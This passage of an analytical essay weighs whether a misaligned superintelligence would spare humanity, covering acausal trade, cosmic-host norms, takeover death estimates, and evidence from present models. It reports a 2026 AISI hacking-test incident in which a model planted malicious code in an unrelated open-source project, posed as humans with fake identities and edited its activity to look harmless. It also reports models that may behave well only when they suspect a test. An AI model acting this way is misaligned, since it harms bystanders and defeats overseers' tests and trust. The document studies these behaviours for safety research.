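This would restore human control over the future, but it is the least convincing part of the proposal. If one group of simulators could persuade an AI to give up the universe, other groups could persuade it too. Greenblatt raised this objection, and Matolcsi agreed that this part of the plan would probably fail.

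Even a successful trade would only move resources from worlds where humanity succeeded to worlds where it failed, without increasing humanity's total share of the universe. The total would shrink if the survivors gave up ten planets for each one they saved. Someone who mainly wanted as many flourishing lives as possible would keep the ten planets. Matolcsi thinks the trade is worthwhile because he doesn't want his friends and their children to be killed. More successes would also give humanity more to trade, so the argument is no reason to be less careful about building AI.

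### Cooperation without a bargain

Some related proposals, such as evidential cooperation in large worlds, don't depend on anyone offering a reward for sparing humans. If the universe is big enough, it probably contains many agents that make decisions in similar ways. An agent that decides to help the others then has evidence that they will also decide to help it.

Suppose each agent can produce 3 units of what the others want, shared equally among them, by giving up 1 unit of what it wants itself. If an agent's choice to cooperate raises the probability that each of the others cooperates by *d*, it expects to gain 3*d* and lose 1, so cooperation is worthwhile if *d* is above one third. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a 2026 critique of ideas about distant civilisations, notes that this kind of cooperation depends on similarity between the agents, not on a negotiated exchange. If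 distant agents reason very differently, *d* may be close to zero.

This would protect humans only if the cooperating agents wanted humans to survive. An AI might make staples for distant agents that value staples and still destroy Earth. If enough of the agents had evolved on planets like ours and cared about creatures like us, the AI might spare Earth for their sake. How well people lived would depend on what those agents valued.

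Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher, thinks distant civilisations would be more likely to agree on general norms than to make individual trades. *Acausal normalcy* (Critch, 2023) argues that they could agree on norms by reasoning about each other, which would take far less computing power than simulating each other. Payor's lemma, a short piece of logic, shows how this reasoning can finish even though each party has to think about the others thinking about it.

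Let *x* mean that everyone follows a certain norm. Suppose everyone has adopted the rule that they will follow it if they can prove the statement "if *x* is provable, then *x* is true". Call this statement S. The argument has four steps:

1. If *x* is true, then S is true, because an "if" statement with a true conclusion is true.
2. So if *x* is provable, S is provable too. By the rule, everyone then follows the norm, so *x* is true.
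3. Step 2 has just shown that if *x* is provable, then *x* is true. This is S, so everyone can prove S.
4. By the rule, everyone therefore follows the norm.

The reasoning ends without anyone having to simulate anyone else. But it assumes everyone has already adopted the rule, and it doesn't show that a superintelligence would gain by adopting it.

Critch suggests that respect for boundaries, such as a person's skin or a country's borders, might be a widely shared norm because very different beings can easily recognise it. A superintelligence that followed such a norm would need people's consent before taking over their planet, so the norm would protect much more than their survival. But Critch doubts that AIs would automatically discover and obey these norms, and says they do not solve AI safety.

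The computer scientist Wei Dai, commenting on the essay, asks why civilisations would settle on norms when they could combine their goals into one. He adds that if most civilisations lose control of their AIs, misaligned AIs might dominate any such cosmic society. These AIs could agree to respect each other's boundaries but not those of the species that built them, just as rival AIs on Earth might agree to respect only each other's property.

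In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a similar society that may already exist. The "cosmic host" is whatever being or group of beings has the most influence over the cosmos. It might consist of simulators, distant superintelligences or gods. Bostrom thinks one probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite and partly because we may be in a simulation.

The host might influence places it couldn't reach. If a new superintelligence cared about something in the host's territory, the host could base its actions there on how it expected the superintelligence to behave. The superintelligence would then have a practical reason to follow the host's norms. Bostrom expects these norms to favour cooperative newcomers that don't insist on having everything their own way.

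He doesn't argue that the norms would protect humans in particular. He suggests the host might prefer an AI that shared human values, since people tend to be satisfied with limited resources. But if most of the host were misaligned AIs that had all ended up with the same goal, they might prefer us to build another one like them. Observers can also give a power reason to be harsh, as the Athenians argued at Melos.

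*What can we say about the cosmic host* points out that this requires many assumptions. Advanced civilisations would have to be rational in roughly the same way, able to coordinate, and interested in what happened far away. Their preferences would have to give newcomers a reason to obey, and a new superintelligence would have to be able to discover those preferences. Some civilisations might prefer to hide, and others might lie dormant for billions of years, waiting for the universe to cool so that they could compute more efficiently. A superintelligence that took the cosmic host seriously might therefore decide to be cautious without knowing whether caution meant sparing humanity.

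## Would it care about humans even slightly, and what do present systems show?

A superintelligence that wanted people to live would have a reason to spare them even if nobody could reward or punish it. By Christiano's estimate, it would need to care only enough to give up about a billionth of its resources. In the discussion below *But why would the AI kill us?*, he told Soares that the crux was whether an AI would care a tiny amount about humanity.

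Soares replied that he had argued only that an AI utterly indifferent to people would kill them. He considered the chance of such indifference a separate question and didn't want to discuss it at length, but he and Christiano set out most of their disagreement about it.

### Small sums for minor causes

A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100. Christiano thinks most people and societies would spend much more than a trillionth of their income on all sorts of goals, such as preserving the environment, helping aliens, treating fictional characters well, respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist, and not killing people they mostly don't care about.

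Christiano expects something similar of AIs because preferences form in messy ways. Human civilisation would have created the AI and dealt with it, and would at first have looked like an important actor in the world. He sees many ways for a mind with that history to end up caring a little about humans, and knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that it wouldn't. He could accept a probability as low as 50 percent that it would care, but not 10 percent.

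The comparison with human spending is weaker than it looks, because humanity is eight billion people with different interests. If one person in a million gave $1 a year to some cause, it would receive $8,000, or 80 times Christiano's $100, even though hardly anyone cared about it. A superintelligence, or a million copies of one, would have only one set of goals, so it would be more like a single person, and most people give nothing to most causes. But people tend to feel some attachment to whoever raised them, and Christiano's point about the AI's history relies on that sort of attachment.

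Christiano says that slight preferences could also count against humans. If an AI loses almost nothing by sparing people, it also gains almost nothing by killing them, so even a faint wish to be rid of them could determine what it does. He lists dislike of humans among the reasons an AI might kill them. On his argument, human survival therefore depends mainly on the AI's attitude to people.

### Caring about something like humans

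Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. He doesn't expect this to save anyone, because the AI might prefer an improved substitute. He compares it to people who decide to preserve the natural environment but might also want to end the suffering of wild animals or adjust nature to their own taste. The result could be very different from what they set out to preserve. An AI with a similar attitude to humanity might replace us with a facsimile, which Soares would count as killing us.

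Dog breeding is a milder example. Breeders who were fond of dogs produced the pug, whose flat face often makes breathing difficult. They cared about dogs partly for their looks, which they could exaggerate through breeding.

An AI could exaggerate much further. Suppose its training has led it to value being thanked. While it is weak, it can get thanks only by helping people, so it seems to care about them. Each person thanks it ten times a day. Later, it learns to write software that produces a million thanks a day with the energy that keeps one person alive. Even if the AI devoted a thousandth of its resources to being thanked, that whole share would go to the software. The share would be far larger than the billionth that Christiano's argument requires, but none of it would go to the people who already existed.

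Soares concludes that making an AI care about humans even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the entire alignment problem, if that care has to survive when the AI becomes extremely capable and reflects on its own values. In his view, the hard part is getting the AI to care about the right thing, and engineers who could do that would have little trouble making it care more.

This is persuasive about concern that engineers would have to instil deliberately, but Christiano's argument is about concern that arises by accident. Many more sets of values would lead an AI to let humans survive than to give them a good future. An AI that wanted every species it found on Earth to continue would be wrong about most of what people value. It might give humans only a small reserve, but it would not replace them with software.

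A commenter on the essay suggests that an AI that learned from human culture might accidentally acquire another form of concern, a general respect for the boundaries of other beings. This norm would protect intelligent octopuses as much as humans, and it would give the AI no reason to create humans if there were none. It would apply to beings that already exist, so replacing them with improved substitutes would not satisfy it.

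Soares could object that a superintelligence would abandon such scruples to gain more of whatever it wanted. The commenter answers that an earlier AI with messy values would build the superintelligence, and would not choose a successor that offended its own principles. This assumes that the earlier AI knows how to pass on its principles. Humans don't yet know how to do that with their AIs, and an AI under pressure from rivals might not wait until it had learned.

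### How likely is mass death after a takeover?

Christiano thinks an AI takeover has about a 50 percent chance of involving billions of deaths, and he rejects estimates of both 99 percent and 1 percent. He worries mainly about war between AIs rather than indifference to humans.

Greenblatt at first gave a 50 percent chance that a misaligned AI that took over would kill more than 99 percent of people. If it did, he thought there was a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone. When someone asked why his figure was so high, he said he was leaning towards a third that day. He later added a note with lower figures to his original comment.

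| Estimate | Condition | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takeover | Billions die | About 50% |
| Greenblatt, original | Misaligned AI takeover | More than 99% die | 50% |
| Greenblatt, original | Misaligned AI takeover | Everyone dies | About 33% |
| Greenblatt, revised | Misaligned AI takeover | More than half die | About 40% |
| Greenblatt, revised | Misaligned AI takeover | More than 99% die | About 20% |

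All these figures assume that a takeover happens. Someone who accepted Greenblatt's revised figures and gave a misaligned takeover a 10 percent chance would put the overall chance of one that killed more than 99 percent of people at 2 percent. Even the revised figures imply that a misaligned takeover would kill at least 30 percent of humanity on average, taking the lowest death toll in each category.

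Greenblatt's optimism comes partly from trade, including trade with distant civilisations, and partly from the chance that AIs will be slightly kind for moral or other reasons. He calls his probabilities extremely rough and says it would be "totally insane to depend on this". They are not lower partly because future humans, AIs or aliens might decide that people alive today have no special claim to be saved, in which case nobody would pay an AI to spare them.

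Greenblatt and Soares also mean different things by "kill". Greenblatt doesn't count it as killing if an AI preserves everyone's brains and later revives them, or if it lets people live out a normal lifespan and then ends human civilisation. Soares gives no probability in the exchange. He says he isn't highly confident that humanity would get nothing, and mentions that it might get an asteroid turned into a computer or a place in an alien zoo. But he thinks every plausible future for humanity after such a takeover involves something he would call death.

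Shulman objected that this matters to the public, because Yudkowsky has said on podcasts that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Shulman argued that most people care much more about whether they and their families will die than about who will control distant galaxies. A wrong prediction could frighten people into supporting a cause for the wrong reason. He compared this to climate activists falsely claiming that missing an emissions target would soon kill everyone. Soares denied misleading anyone and pointed out that people who believe in an afterlife still warn their friends about lethal dangers.

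Another reader was surprised by the discussion, having assumed that nearly everyone in the field put the chance of extinction above 90 percent if AI was misaligned. The reader no longer knew what people meant by "P(doom)", a common shorthand for the probability of disaster. It can refer to a takeover, extinction or any very bad outcome, so two people can give the same number and still disagree about whether an AI would spare anyone.

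### An attack on a bystander

A reader asked Soares why today's language models, which seem to care more than a little about people, don't count as evidence against his view. He replied that a model's ability to predict what a caring person would write is not much evidence that the model cares. Even if it did care about something similar, he would expect the similarity to break down once it had great power. A better test of concern is what a model does when harming someone would help it complete a task.

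An accidental test of this kind took place in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, was measuring how well several models could hack. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, each model had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. To measure the models' full abilities, the institute let them use the internet and switched off their developers' filters against dangerous hacking. The public cannot use the models in this form.

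The institute ran the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, a model acted against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the test. The institute counted 19 such actions, two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

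In the most serious run, a mistake in the instructions ruled out the intended solution. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), which summarises Anthropic's account, Mythos 5 first tried methods that the rules allowed, and failed. It then decided that it could get into the network by planting malicious code in a public software project whose developers had no connection to the test. It submitted the code and wrote to the project's maintainers while posing as a human.

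An outside developer examined other code the model had uploaded, found that it was malicious and warned the maintainers. Mythos 5 responded by creating another fake identity to vouch for its work and editing some of its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer rejected the code, but the model kept applying pressure until it used up the run's computing allowance.

The institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving the test system and stopped all the runs within about an hour. But the institute said that in several cases the margin between failure and success had been narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

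The maintainers were bystanders. Mythos 5 had no goal that concerned them, but it treated their project as the way to the data. It behaved like the agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, which enters a region it doesn't care about to get something it can use elsewhere. Nobody had told it to deceive people. The institute attributes the deception to persistence with a very difficult task. It says the faulty instructions were only part of the explanation, since in some runs models broke the limits even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

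AIs also cooperated with each other in the incident. One model left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and instructions for using accounts it had created. Models in later runs found and used these. The cooperation was on a very small scale, but it shows that AIs can help each other at bystanders' expense without first negotiating an alliance.

### Did it know that the victim was real?

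In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the test. If it believed they were, the incident would be weaker evidence about its concern for people, just as shooting characters in a video game doesn't necessarily make a player dangerous to anyone.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this explanation for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). During long tasks, AI models often work from a summary of their work so far. The researchers produced such a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They then inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real human unrelated to the test and that the internet connection was real.

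The researchers used each edited summary in two ways. They let Mythos 5 continue the task for up to 50 turns, with a simulator in place of the internet so that it could not harm anyone. Separately, they asked it questions about the maintainer and the limits of the test. After about four additions, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But with all 16 additions, it still went on with the attack in every replay.

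They also added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. It still attacked in 3 of 25 replays, far fewer than before. Information about the victim had changed only the model's answers, but a direct order usually changed its actions. The most natural reading is that Mythos 5 held back because of the order, not out of concern for the maintainer. Such obedience protects bystanders only while someone can give orders and thinks to give the right one.

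Other models also showed the gap between answers and actions seen in Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on what the models were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in Mythos 5 and two other Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

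Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that an AI maintained the project because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They take this as evidence of "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it carry on with the task.

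Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the models' attacks included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. This fits Redwood's worry that an AI might never act on a very slight preference for people to survive.

Anthropic's own replays had a more encouraging result. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays that started from an early point, but in 13 percent when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to include the thought that its actions might harm real people. Once the attack was under way, however, the model stopped on its own in only 2 percent of replays, and in only 5 percent when the edited transcript made clear that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that a kind of momentum had built up.

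The two sets of replays are compatible. The institute started its replays when Mythos 5 was already about to submit the code, and changed the facts available to the model. Anthropic's successful edit came earlier and added a thought about harm to the model's own reasoning. Mythos 5 may therefore have had some concern for people that affected its choice of plan if the thought of harm came up early enough.

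The incident also doesn't show that this concern was zero. Mythos 5 could see no permitted way to finish its task, so sparing the maintainer would have meant giving up nearly everything it was trying to achieve. We would expect the same behaviour if it valued the maintainer's safety, say, a tenth as much as success. A superintelligence that had to give up only a billionth of what it wanted would spare people even if it cared about them far less than that. But the concern would have to be for actual people, and it would have to come to mind.

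### Newer models

Järviniemi and colleagues created 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out how common such attacks were. Each gave the model a permitted target and a summary of failed attempts to reach it. The researchers recorded how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
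| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5, beginning the attack between 0 and 13 percent of the time in Anthropic's own replays. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the company and the institute disagree about why. Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, while the institute can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised a test.

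There is some evidence for the institute's worry. Mythos 5 considered the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of the simulated challenges. The newer Anthropic models considered it much more often, and models that suspected such a test generally didn't attack. If an AI behaves well only when it thinks someone is checking, its good behavior is not evidence that it cares about bystanders.

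OpenAI's models became more likely to attack with each version, from 0 percent for GPT-5.5 to 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5 mainly gave practical obstacles as its reason for not attacking, and a more capable model can overcome more obstacles, so the 0 percent offers limited reassurance. However, GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 percent of its runs that the results it saw were fabricated, so its 32 percent may overstate how often it would attack real people.

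Such incidents seem to have been rare elsewhere. Anthropic had already found four in cybersecurity tests where it told Claude it was in a simulation but had mistakenly connected it to the internet. The company then had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access, and found no other case as severe. This is reassuring about how often present models harm outsiders, but it is weaker evidence of what they would do if they could finish a task only by harming someone, since few tasks are like that.

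### Games with partners who can't hit back

Researchers have also studied how models treat weaker parties in simple economic games. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the split. The recipient has no leverage, so a purely selfish dictator keeps everything. In experiments with people, dictators give away about 28 percent on average.

Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, gave this choice to eight language models from different companies. They worded the request in ten neutral ways and repeated each wording ten times, for up to 100 answers in each setting. They also varied the amount, the currency and the general instructions a model receives before a conversation.

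Most of the models usually gave away half. Versions of Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away more than half, while a small version of Qwen more often favoured itself. Gemini became more generous as the sum grew, whereas people tend to become less generous. It also gave away far more when the researchers wrote "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin", so its generosity doesn't look like a settled attitude to the recipient.

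The money was imaginary, and a model that gave away $5 had no other use for it. Einwiller and colleagues mention that the models may have no self-interest to overcome, or may choose an equal split as a safe answer. The experiment is better evidence that models have learned what people consider fair than that they would give up something they were pursuing. The institute's direct questions have the same limitation, since Mythos 5 often answered them correctly and then attacked anyway.

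Models treated weaker parties much worse in a longer game. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) had four copies of the same model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. In each round, every player decided how much to take. If less than $12 was left, the pool collapsed and the game ended. Otherwise, the remaining money doubled, up to $120.

A player scored a third of a point for each dollar it took, and each of the four players scored a quarter of a point for each dollar left in the pool. By taking another dollar, a player therefore gained a twelfth of a point in that round, while each of the others lost a quarter of a point.

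Borah compared four versions of the game. In the first, all the players were equal and could take up to $30 each. In the second, one player was a "boss", who chose after seeing what the others had taken. In the third, a "king" also chose last and could take everything that was left. In the fourth, the king also told the others how large the pool was, and could lie about it. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds, for six of the eleven models. Each figure comes from only five runs.

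| Model | Equal players | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across all eleven models, adding a dominant player reduced the survival rate by up to 87 percent. The more the dominant player took, the sooner the pool collapsed. GPT-5 kept the pool going in every run with equal players and every run with a boss, but in none with a king, and the difference between these runs was how much it could take.

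Many of the kings also lowered their own scores. If the other players take nothing, a king who takes the whole $120 in the first round scores 40 and ends the game. A king who instead takes $60 in each of the first 11 rounds and everything in the last scores 35 × 11 + 40 = 425. GPT-4o-mini's king took 96 percent of what was left, and the pool collapsed almost immediately. That was a failure to plan ahead as much as a lack of concern for the other players. A superintelligence would presumably not make this mistake, so these collapses are poor evidence about how it would behave.

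The successful kings are more relevant. Borah shows runs in which GPT-4o and o3 kept the pool going to the end. In both, the king took very little in the early rounds and a large share only in the last. A player who cared about the others would have had no reason to change at the end, but a selfish, patient one would, because after the last round it had no more use for the pool or the people who shared it.

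These results come from only a handful of runs with models that are no longer among the strongest, and a model might treat the last round of a game as a cue to collect its winnings. Still, for 11 rounds an observer could not have told whether the king was being kind or waiting for the last round to act.

### While humans can still retrain it

The recipient in the dictator game has no power over the AI, but in all of these experiments the AI's developers could still retrain it or switch it off. Nobody has been able to observe how an AI treats people once it knows that no human can do anything to it.

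Present systems still provide some evidence about what training produces. They learn from an enormous amount of writing by people who mostly care about other people, and companies then train them further to be helpful and honest. They don't look like the random agents in Gallow's and Tarsney's models, whose desires have no particular connection to people. Most of the AI systems in the dictator game divided the money equally without anyone asking them to be fair. This evidence supports Christiano's view that an AI with this kind of training would probably not be completely indifferent to humans.

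It is less clear that the attitude would survive further training. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have worked less well on long, difficult tasks than on direct questions. A superintelligence would probably need much more training on such tasks, since these are what companies most want it to do. If that training rewards success more reliably than consideration for outsiders, human writing could have less and less influence on its behaviour.

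Tests of good behaviour also can't easily distinguish a model that cares about people from one that is indifferent but careful. Suppose we think the two are equally likely, and that a caring model passes 99 percent of tests while a careful one passes 90 percent. One pass raises the probability that the model cares from 50 to only 52 percent, and ten independent passes raise it to 72 percent. A single failure on the first test would lower it to 9 percent. But if the careful model could recognise every test, it would always pass, and no number of passes would raise our estimate.

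Failures are therefore more informative than successes, although a model that fails may only have misunderstood its situation. The institute recommends that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that its surroundings are simulated. Some models also write this when they are doing real work for real users. A model that harms people whenever it can persuade itself that they aren't real is dangerous, even if it cares about people it believes are real.

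More realistic tests would help, and the institute is working on them. It left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay results because the model so often concluded that its surroundings were simulated. As models become more capable, testers will find it harder to convince them that nobody is watching. For a superintelligence, they would have to convincingly simulate a situation in which it had already escaped human control, and then trust that it wasn't acting differently because it suspected a test.
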